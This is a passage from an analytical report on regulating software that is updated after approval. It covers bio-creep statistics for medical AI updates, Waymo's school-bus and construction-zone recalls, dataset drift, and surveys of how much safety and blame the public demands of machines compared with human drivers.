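- aACP-BABR limits bad approvals as a share of all approvals, and also limits how often a bad version becomes the benchmark for later ones.

Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple rules. The two stricter rules controlled it and had little effect on the approval of useful updates. These simulations show that plausible rules can fail, but not how often real companies produce a declining series of updates.

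The stricter rules limit the total error allowed across the whole series of updates. Suppose a company submits 50 versions that are all just bad enough to deserve rejection. If each has a 2.5% chance of passing, about 1.25 will pass on average. To lower that average to 0.2, the regulator has to cut the chance for each version to 0.4%. The company would then need about 56% more test X-rays to give a good update the same chance of approval as before, which seems a modest burden.

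Regulators can also limit the decline by comparing updates against a different version. The table again starts at 90% and allows a loss of 1 percentage point.

| Each update may be at most 1 point worse than | Lowest detection rate after ten updates |
|---|---|
| The previous version | 80% |
| The original | 89% |
| The best version so far | 89%, or higher if any version improved |

For devices with a predetermined change control plan, the FDA recommends comparing each updated version with the original. This limits how far performance can fall below the original level, but it does not protect later improvements. If the original found 90% of cancers and the fourth version found 95%, a fifth version that found only 89% could still pass if the comparison allowed a one-point drop from the original.

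Comparing each update with the best version so far would protect earlier gains, but the best score is usually partly luck. If a company tested ten equally good versions, each on a fresh set of 2,000 X-rays showing cancer, the highest score would be about 1 percentage point above the true detection rate. A later version that was just as good would then look worse. The company can avoid this by testing both versions on the same new X-rays.

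All of these rules become less reliable when the patients change. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the earlier error control works only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients over time, so the follow-up develops approval rules that allow for such shifts.

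### Waymo's recalls

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect has to file a recall, even if the fix is a wireless software update. These filings are some of the best public evidence of what individual updates do.

The clearest case of an update making a car less safe involves school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars had long had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes wrongly calculated that a Waymo stopped for a school bus was blocking it, so the car drove on while children might still be crossing.

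The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the software fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest that same week. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), carrying a Reuters report). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's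 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company, points out that opening the inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

We can't tell from the count alone whether the correction worked, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Vehicles drove with the fault for about two months before it was corrected, and NHTSA opened its inquiry almost a year later. If there had been 10 violations in those two months and 20 in the next eight, two-thirds would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have halved. A growing fleet would also raise the later count, making the correction look even less effective.

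At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Better software for waiting at buses would not necessarily prevent the assistant's mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus at the same stop, so human drivers set a low standard for comparison here.

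Waymo has had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says six of its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. It restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but in May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo took its cars off freeways again, updated the software to recognise construction zones better, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

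The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused its freeway service in every other market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo is still working on a lasting remedy.

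Over the same year, Waymo continued to report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall even if some updates add a fault or fail to remove one. The danger to road workers hardly affects the fleet's average, much as Burton feared when he described a car that misclassified them.

Recall filings can't show whether updates make systems safer on balance, because companies file them for failures and not for crashes that an update prevented.

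### When the patients change

A medical program that is never updated can also become less accurate. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the program was raising false alarms (Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

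The decline can be much slower. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) followed several models built from the records of American veterans' hospitals. Over the following years, the models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself, which a test of the ranking alone would have missed. A doctor who treated everyone above a 10% predicted risk would have treated more and more patients whose true risk was below 10%.

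So a regulator who forbids updates does not thereby keep performance constant. Drift can also make good updates look harmful, as in this invented example:

| | X-rays from the year of approval | X-rays three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 90% of cancers found | 84% |
| Updated version | 91% | 88% |

With the hospital's new scanners, the original version's detection rate would fall from 90% to 84%. The updated version detects 88%, so the updates recovered 4 of the 6 points lost. A regulator that compared 88% with the original's old score of 90% might mistake the difference for bio-creep, reject the update and leave patients with a worse program.

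### New errors behind a better average

An update can also improve a program's average performance and still do harm, if it fails in cases that the old version handled correctly. Doctors learn where a program is reliable and check those cases less closely. Suppose the old X-ray program misses 100 cancers, all of them faint or unusual. Doctors know about this weakness and catch half of the missed cancers, so 50 patients go undiagnosed.

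The new version misses only 80 cancers, but 50 of these are ordinary ones that the old version always found. Doctors catch 15 of the 30 faint cancers but only 5 of the 50 ordinary ones, because they have stopped looking carefully for ordinary cancers. Now 60 patients go undiagnosed, although the program makes 20% fewer errors.

An update can surprise passengers and other drivers in the same way. A parent who has seen robotaxis wait for the school bus all spring has no reason to expect them to behave differently in September.

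Makers can look for such losses with regression tests, which run each new version on cases that earlier versions handled correctly. In the X-ray example, a regression test on ordinary cancers would reveal the 50 new errors. A car's tests might include a long wait for a school bus with its stop arm out, repeated with the bus and other traffic in different positions.

A rule against any new error would be too strict for retrained software. Even the X-ray update that met its plan's limits missed some cancers that the original had found. A more practical rule would allow no failures on a short list of critical cases and a limited number elsewhere. Regression tests would still cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Waymo could add the cone layouts from May to its tests, but a closure in October might look different.

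Staged release, in which an update goes to a few cars before the rest, is meant to catch faults that tests miss. How much it helps depends on how often the fault appears. Waymo received its 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks, roughly one every four days across the fleet. If the faulty version had run on 5% of the cars for four weeks, and citations had been the only warning, Waymo would have had a 28% chance of receiving at least one. Running it on 25% of the cars would have raised the chance to 81%, but five times as many cars with the fault would have been passing school buses.

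Better monitoring would improve those odds. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, without a citation. A maker can also choose which cars get an update first. If the update may affect how cars behave around school buses, the maker can start with cars that drive past schools in term time, because it would learn very little about that behavior from a July release.

If a fault appears, the maker can sometimes roll the software back to the previous version. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August release, so an earlier version did not have it, but returning to that version would have meant losing the release's other improvements. Waymo instead developed a correction, which reached the last car 18 days after the decision to deploy it. A maker could act faster by deciding before each release which events would trigger an automatic rollback.

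Rolling back an update doesn't help when earlier versions have the same fault. The June recall for construction zones covered fifth-generation software going back to March 2022, so Waymo may have had no safe version to return to. It kept the cars off freeways instead. It had responded similarly in April, after an empty car drove into a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted driving that same day at times and places where flooding was more likely on faster roads. Narrowing the operating domain reduces service but is much less likely than new driving software to create a fault elsewhere.

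To roll back a system that learns continuously, the maker needs saved copies and has to know which one came before the fault. If each car learns separately, a fleet of 4,000 cars needs 4,000 sets of copies. The maker also has to remove the data that caused the problem, or the restored version may learn the same mistake again.

### How to find out which pattern prevails

The necessary comparison is fairly easy to make for diagnostic programs. A hospital can run the original version on every new X-ray alongside the current one, without showing doctors the original's results. Once the patients' true diagnoses are known, the hospital can separate the effect of updates from the effect of new scanners or patients, as in the table above. If the current version usually does better than the original on the same patients, updates are helping. If it does better than the original but worse than last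 year's version, the program is starting to lose its earlier gains.

Comparing versions of driving software on the road is harder, because two versions cannot drive the same car at once. A maker could assign the old and new versions to cars at random in the same cities, so that weather and traffic affect both equally. If each half of the fleet drove 2 million miles a week, and the old version had injury crashes at Waymo's recent rate, the maker would need about four months to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Many versions are replaced sooner than that, but counting near misses would take less time. Results from many updates could also show whether updates usually make the software safer or less safe.

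Regulators would also need to know how often cars meet the situations in which they fail. Counts of illegal school-bus passes, for example, are little use for comparing versions without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered under each one. Makers would also have to report the updates they rejected or rolled back. Otherwise the published record would leave out many bad updates, and a company whose development process was getting worse could look safe until a bad update reached the whole fleet.

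## How much safer than people do the public say machines must be?

Releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, as in RAND's model, saves lives only if people ride in them. In a national survey described in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), only 11% of Americans said they would ride in such a car, and most of the others wanted a much safer one. Surveys in other countries have also found that people demand more safety from machines than from human drivers, but how much more depends heavily on the question asked.

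### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). The researchers surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and inferred the figure by comparing two groups, rather than asking anyone directly how much safer a self-driving car should be.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent randomly assigned 239 people to answer questions about human-driven cars and 260 to answer questions about self-driving ones. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths. They then rated eight levels of fatal risk, from 1 death a year per 1,000 people to 1 per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

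The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve for each kind of car. If x is the yearly risk of death, the share of people who accept it is

- human-driven cars: −0.079 ln x − 0.535
- self-driving cars: −0.072 ln x − 0.539

They then used the curves to find the risk that a given share of people would accept from each kind of car, and divided one risk by the other.

| Share who accept the risk | Human-driven, deaths per million people a year (China) | Self-driving, deaths per million people a year (China) | Ratio, China | Ratio, South Korea |
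|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.030 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 0.048 | 0.0075 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

The Chinese ratios average 4.7. The Korean ratios, from a later survey of 549 people by Liu, Wang and Vincent, average 5.5. The averages for injuries were lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea, so the multiple depends on the harm even within one survey.

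The multiples are large because the curves are fairly flat. In the Chinese survey, cutting the risk of self-driving cars tenfold raised acceptance by only about 17 percentage points. At a risk of one in a million, the curves put acceptance at 56% for human driving and 46% for self-driving. On these curves, that 10-point gap is equivalent to a fourfold difference in risk.

The last two Chinese ratios also rest on guesswork, because their figures for self-driving cars are below 0.1 deaths per million people, the lowest risk that anyone rated. Without those two rows, the Chinese average is about 4.

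A more serious difficulty is that most respondents also rejected human driving at its current level of risk. The World Health Organization estimated that China had 188 road deaths per million people a year. The rate had to fall to about one-ninetieth of that level before half the sample accepted human driving. By the fitted curve, only about 14% accepted the estimated rate, though most respondents presumably still travelled by road.

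Part of the explanation may be that the researchers treated "hard to accept" as a refusal. In HSE's terms, many people tolerate road deaths without accepting them, and "hard to accept" reasonably describes that attitude.

The same survey answers can support a demand that self-driving cars be about four times as safe as the human driving people say they would accept, or nearly 400 times as safe as current traffic. Liu, Yang and Xu call the first level of risk tolerable. For the second, which they call broadly acceptable, they use a hundredfold improvement on current traffic. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu called the results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey.

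### The same taxi ride with and without a driver

Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car. In both cases the taxi had "the average safety performance of all human drivers". On a scale from 1 to 10, the students rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.4 with the human driver and 4.7 with the self-driving car. A group of 273 Korean students gave ratings of 4.6 and 4.0.

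Lower trust in the machine explained part of the gap in both countries. Fear did not explain the gap, but it helped explain why the Korean students were less willing to get into the self-driving taxi. Some of them may not have believed the stated safety level, in which case they were rating what they thought was a higher risk.

The researchers then told another 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. This group rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6, the same as the earlier group's rating for the human driver, although the ride still frightened them more. The researchers saw this as support for "four to five times". But they tested no safety level between one and five times the average driver's, and a taxi twice as safe might have been rated just as acceptable. They say their scheme of risk levels is not for immediate regulatory use.

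### Drivers who think they are better than average

To find out why people demand so much safety from machines, Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride with Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would take it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. They answered on a slider from 0% (the accident rate of the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

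The safer people thought they were as drivers, the safer they said the car had to be. This makes sense if they judged their own driving correctly. Someone who has half as many accidents as the average driver would be in more danger in a car that is only 10% safer than average.

Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few very bad ones raise the average number of accidents. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, nine of the ten are better than the average of one. But only half can be in the safer half, so in a second survey, of 896 people, the researchers asked respondents to rank their safety against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

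Ranks are better evidence of overconfidence, but they are hard to turn into a threshold, because a car that is safer than 80% of drivers might have half the average number of accidents, or a tenth. The second survey's wording made this harder. It explained safety as a reduction in the risk of death and asked how safe a car would have to be before people bought one, but it recorded the answers as a rank for a car they would ride in.

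Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found the same pattern in an online sample of American drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. The demand about public roads is harder to justify than the others, because a very safe driver, who may have no safety reason to buy the car, would still benefit if worse drivers nearby bought it.

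Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that this illusion is slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If so, correcting it should help. In a study of 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct it by having half of them read that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. Their average estimate of their own rank fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they required less of human drivers, but their requirements for self-driving cars hardly changed.

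A short explanation on a screen is a weak treatment, so the illusion may still matter, but the result suggests that something else also keeps people's demands high. On average, people in this study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Only the 11-point gap is specific to machines. The rest seems to be a general wish for a good driver, which people seldom act on, since they take taxis every day without knowing the driver's record.

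However, a few people had a very low safety threshold for self-driving cars. In the second survey, 19 of the 449 people asked about self-driving cars would have ridden in one that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, compared with only one of the 447 people asked about human drivers.

### Acceptable error rates in medicine

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2022 survey of staff in a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department. The department had just begun using a program that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the program had misdiagnosed its first patient. The 44 respondents accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI. They therefore wanted AI to make about 40% fewer errors than human readers, a much smaller demand than the one in Tianjin.

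The survey was a quick poll on a phone app, and the staff included secretaries as well as radiologists. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answer about AI. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would have made the averages 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI.

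The staff's standard was also stricter than what anyone had achieved in earlier tests, where human readers differed from experts in 10–14% of cases and this program in 13%. The program therefore fell short of the standard, and some of the staff's colleagues may have too.

Larger surveys of doctors had similar results. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* covered eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and cancer specialists. For disease screening, 64% thought AI would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80% thought so for helping a specialist reach a diagnosis. The higher figure for diagnosis is a little surprising, since a specialist can catch some of the machine's mistakes, but doctors may see little use in advice that is no better than their own judgment.

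In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. Two of them explained that a machine may repeat the same mistake across many patients, a concern a regulator could share.

But *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports that it mattered little to patients whether a human or AI made the decision. The researchers asked them to rank packages of care that differed in the error rate, in whether anyone checked the result and in whether a human or AI decided. The error rate and the check mattered most. Some of the same patients, however, wrote in their comments that AI should not be used at all.

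The ranking task forced people to choose between a human and a lower error rate, which most surveys don't do, so it may be a better guide to what patients would accept if they had to give something up to keep a human in charge. It also suggests that when people demand more of machines, part of what they want is a second opinion. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of 3,488 American adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, but that people were more open to AI when a human reviewed its work.

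### Six workshops in Britain

Before the British government drafted its safety principles for automated vehicles, it held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed what would count as careful and competent driving (Department for Transport, *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, 2026).

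People described such driving as anticipating hazards, leaving space, staying calm and being considerate. They seldom thought of crash rates until the organisers raised them. A few proposed a standard based on other drivers, such as a driving instructor or the top 5%.

Many participants at first took "careful and competent" to mean roughly average, and most found an average standard unacceptable. Support for the "careful and competent" standard grew once the organisers showed them a chart that placed such a driver well above average.

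| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The chart probably helped, but these people had also spent the session learning about road deaths and what the vehicles can do, so the survey cannot isolate the chart's effect. They were also not a representative sample of the country.

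The organisers also described road incidents and asked whether a careful and competent driver could have been involved. Participants rarely found enough of an excuse, and said that such a driver would have avoided the incident, but one non-driver in Leicester thought automated cars deserved the leniency we give to people. UN Regulation 157 allows crashes that its simulated careful driver could not have avoided. If the public thinks a careful driver never crashes, it may see every such crash as proof that the car should not have been approved.

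### What people do where robotaxis operate

By some measures, Waymo's cars have already reached the safety multiple found in Tianjin. The company's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, and the insurers' count of crashes serious enough to involve the police gives a factor of 3.2. The Tianjin figure was for deaths, which nobody can yet compare reliably, but for injuries the Chinese sample wanted a factor of only 2.4.

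This has not persuaded most people who live near the cars. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted between February and May. It found that 9% considered autonomous vehicles such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport surveyed. The results do not show whether people distrusted the technology or the human drivers around it.

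In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% of 1,112 US adults thought a pedestrian at a crosswalk was safer if the approaching car had an average human driver, and 11% thought the pedestrian was safer if it was driverless. Waymo's latest figures on injured pedestrians suggest that driverless cars are safer, but many people have probably never seen these figures or do not trust them because they come from the company.

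Use is also still low. About 5% of the Los Angeles sample had taken a driverless ride in the past year, compared with 28% who had used a service like Uber with a driver. Waymo does not serve the whole county, and people also choose rides by price and waiting time, so the low figure doesn't show that the rest refused. The 5% amounts to about 64 people, too few to show much about how riders' demands differ from everyone else's.

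Riders may also be considering dangers other than crashes. In the survey, 21% of women considered driverless rides safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver. A woman who takes a robotaxi home at night may have accepted a crash risk she is unsure about to avoid a danger she knows. Her choice shows that she finds the journey as a whole acceptable, not that she would accept its crash rate on its own.

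Polls about willingness to use driverless cars give mixed results. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. YouGov found that 85% of 1,000 British adults would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same, and 59% would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. If the 59% meant that literally, no multiple of human safety would satisfy them. But The Harris Poll's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* found that more people expected to use the taxis than felt comfortable with them. Real robotaxis may also be cheaper or arrive sooner, so people will seldom face the equal choice that YouGov described.

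### How steady the answers are

Nearly everyone in these surveys was judging something they had never used, and such opinions can change quickly. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after widely reported deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. The British workshops shifted opinion about a benchmark by 35 points in a single session, and participants said they would want less proof once the vehicles were familiar.

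Another weakness is that respondents had to judge very small risks. At 50% acceptance, the Tianjin multiple separates a yearly risk of about 1 in 480,000 from one of 1 in 2 million. Few people have any feeling for that difference, and Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that poor numeracy could have distorted the curves. Someone unsure what a risk means may judge it by its place in the list, so a different list might have produced different curves. The Chinese results were similar when the questions gave deaths per kilometre instead of deaths per person, which is somewhat reassuring.

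A regulator also should not apply a multiple from one country to another. The Chinese and Korean averages are close, but interviewers recruited both samples in places such as parks and shopping malls, and neither sample represents its country. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

The evidence so far fairly strongly suggests that many people want machines to be clearly safer than the average driver. The figure of four to five times is much less certain, and a regulator who used it would be enforcing a number that no respondent gave.

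### Nobody mentioned learning

These figures come from questions about a machine whose safety stays the same. Liu, Wang and Vincent told their students that the car had no steering wheel or pedals and that passengers could read or sleep, but did not mention updates. Respondents to the American surveys were asked for one level of safety, and those in the Danish poll were asked only how often AI may be wrong.

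If a system keeps learning after approval, it is unclear which version "five times as safe" would apply to. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, and a self-driving car causes 4 in its first year, 2 in its second and 1 in its third. If it drives the same distance each year, it is 4.3 times as safe as human drivers over the three years, but only 2.5 times as safe in the first. The same rates in reverse order give the same average, yet people would surely object more to a car that became more dangerous every year.

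People could demand more safety from a system that keeps learning, or less. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that approved medical AI is usually locked, so it cannot learn from its mistakes the way a new colleague would. They suggest that staff might forgive a program that could adapt. Their poll did not test this, though other researchers have run experiments on algorithms that learn. A patient could equally accept a program because of its test results and then worry when someone changes it.

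Participants in the British workshops came closest to discussing systems that keep learning after approval, mostly without prompting. A driver in Leicester feared that companies would put all their effort into the launch and that "things start getting diluted over the years". Non-drivers there wanted the cars to learn from one another, but also wanted assurance that quality would not fall after approval. Drivers in Norfolk asked about software updates in places with a poor connection. People across the groups expected the standard to hold or rise over time.

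A survey could test this cheaply. It would describe the same car, with the same current safety record, to everyone, but tell half of them that its software will never change and the other half that the maker will retrain it every two months. If the second group demanded a safer car, the difference would be the first measurement of how much extra safety the public wants from a car that keeps learning after approval.

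## Do people judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's?

When an empty Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the same stopped school bus in Austin, federal investigators wrote a report about the Waymo. They had a good reason to single it out, because a weakness in Waymo's system could affect thousands of cars, so the report doesn't by itself show a double standard. To test for one, researchers usually show different groups of people the same error and change only whether a person or a machine made it.

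Researchers have measured four reactions: loss of trust, blame, demands for compensation or punishment, and willingness to use the system again. People tend to abandon a forecasting program faster than a human forecaster after watching it make mistakes. They blame a driverless car slightly more than a human driver for the same crash, but if a person shares control of the car and also makes a mistake, they mostly blame the person. They also seem to want more compensation when automation causes a crash, though there is less evidence for that.

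### Watching a forecaster make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

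In later studies, people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, or chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and almost twice as large for the states. But people who had watched both forecasters were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform.

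| Study | People | Task | Alternative to the model | Largest possible drop in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | Own forecasts | 41 points |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 16 points |
| 4 | 354 | Students | Another participant's forecasts | 24 points |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, which set an upper limit on each drop. The effect was much weaker where the model's advantage was larger. In Study 3a, it was not statistically clear among people who had seen the model outperform them.

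Study 4 is the most relevant because it compared the model with another participant, and people may forgive themselves more easily than a stranger. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.86 among those who had watched the model. The corresponding figures for the other participant were 3.11 and 2.79. Confidence was 0.44 points lower for the model and 0.32 lower for the person. That difference is fairly small, but the person had made larger mistakes.

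Across the studies, people who had watched the model were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, but most of them bet on the human. A survey that measures only trust could therefore underestimate how many people will stop using a system.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, made a cleaner comparison by giving a human adviser and an algorithm exactly the same record. Their 452 participants estimated how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day. They then saw an estimate from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software" and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

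weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 5,000 calls, receives advice of 6,000 and settles on 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

People who knew nothing about the software's record gave its advice an average weight of 75%, while those who had seen it make eight imperfect forecasts gave it 40%. For the human expert's advice, the weights were 58% and 64%. So after identical mistakes, people relied on the software 24 percentage points less than on the expert. This is probably the most direct evidence of a double standard, but it is imprecise, because the standard error is about 13 points and the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 50.

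### Blame for the same crash

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) asked 198 people, and later another 317, to read short stories about a driving mistake that caused a crash. Some people read about a human driver and others about an automated car that made the same mistake. In both experiments, people blamed the automated car more.

The gap was small, about 0.3 standard deviations in each experiment. In the second, the published statistics imply a difference of 5 or 6 points on a 100-point scale. The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. Average blame was 73 points for a mistake in a simple situation and 47 for a mistake in a complex one, whether a person or a machine was driving. People evidently do not treat every machine error as inexcusable. Franklin and colleagues argue that news coverage and social influence would magnify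 the gap. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

Peng Liu, who also worked on the Tianjin survey behind "four to five times as safe", found a similar asymmetry for cars that a human supervises. Participants read about hypothetical crashes caused by either the automation or the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. They blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for the automation's crashes than they blamed the driver for the driver's. They also judged the automation's crashes to be more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed.

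In another experiment, by Edmond Awad and colleagues, a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed the machine for its mistake about as much as they blamed the human for theirs, according to Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car*. This conflicts with Liu's result, perhaps because the stories or questions differed. But if the true gap is as small as the one Franklin and colleagues found, only some experiments will detect it.

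People also judge machines more harshly for deliberate choices. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants read about unavoidable crashes in which the driver had to sacrifice either the person in the car or one or more pedestrians. They judged a human driver's actions to be morally better than an automated car's. The gap shrank when the researchers made the car seem more human. These results suggest that the harsher standard is not only about competence. The stories contain no driving error, however, so they cannot show how people would react to a car that failed to see a pedestrian.

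### When a person shares the controls

Awad and colleagues got a very different result when both drivers erred, for instance when the machine made a bad decision and the human failed to correct it. People then blamed the human much more than the machine, whichever erred first. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore its manufacturers. He worried that people would react too little to such crashes.

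People blame the driver even when the driver could have done little to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that a driver's awareness and ability to intervene had deteriorated, but held the driver no less responsible, even when the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally. The paper also cites studies in which people held the car or its manufacturer more responsible when the driver had no way to override a fully automated car.

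People are likely to blame a robotaxi's errors mostly on the machine or its maker, because the passenger cannot take over the driving. A diagnostic program is more like the shared car if a doctor signs off each result. If people judge these two cases the same way, they may blame the doctor for missing a cancer that the program also missed, and criticize the program less than it deserves. The driving experiments make this plausible but do not test it.

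Whom people blame also affects how they find problems with updates. If a retrained program starts to miss an ordinary kind of cancer and patients blame their doctors, their complaints may not prompt anyone to check the new version.

### Compensation and punishment

In Liu's experiments, people thought a victim should receive more compensation if automation had caused the crash. The Society for Risk Analysis does not give amounts, so it is hard to tell whether the difference would matter in court.

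It is also unclear whether people were reacting to the automation or to the company behind it. Many people might want a large company to pay more than a private driver, even if the company employed a human driver who made the same mistake. An experiment could separate the two reactions by comparing a driverless taxi with a taxi driven by an employee, with the same company paying in both cases.

Punishment is harder to compare, because a court can disqualify or imprison a driver but can't do anything equivalent to software. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, and that courts instead have to ask which people made which decisions. They think public blame can still be useful, because it may show that people cannot understand how a system works, that they had no way to overrule it, or that it crossed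 a moral line. A single blame score combines these different complaints. Someone who gives a car 80 points for a crash may be angry at its software, at the company that released it, or at the regulator that let it onto the road.

### Evidence that people like algorithms

Many people start out willing to trust an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites work by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people followed identical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst's participants were also more confident in the model than in the human before they saw the model perform. Berger and colleagues expected the same result, but their software's initial 17-point advantage was too uncertain to count as a clear preference.

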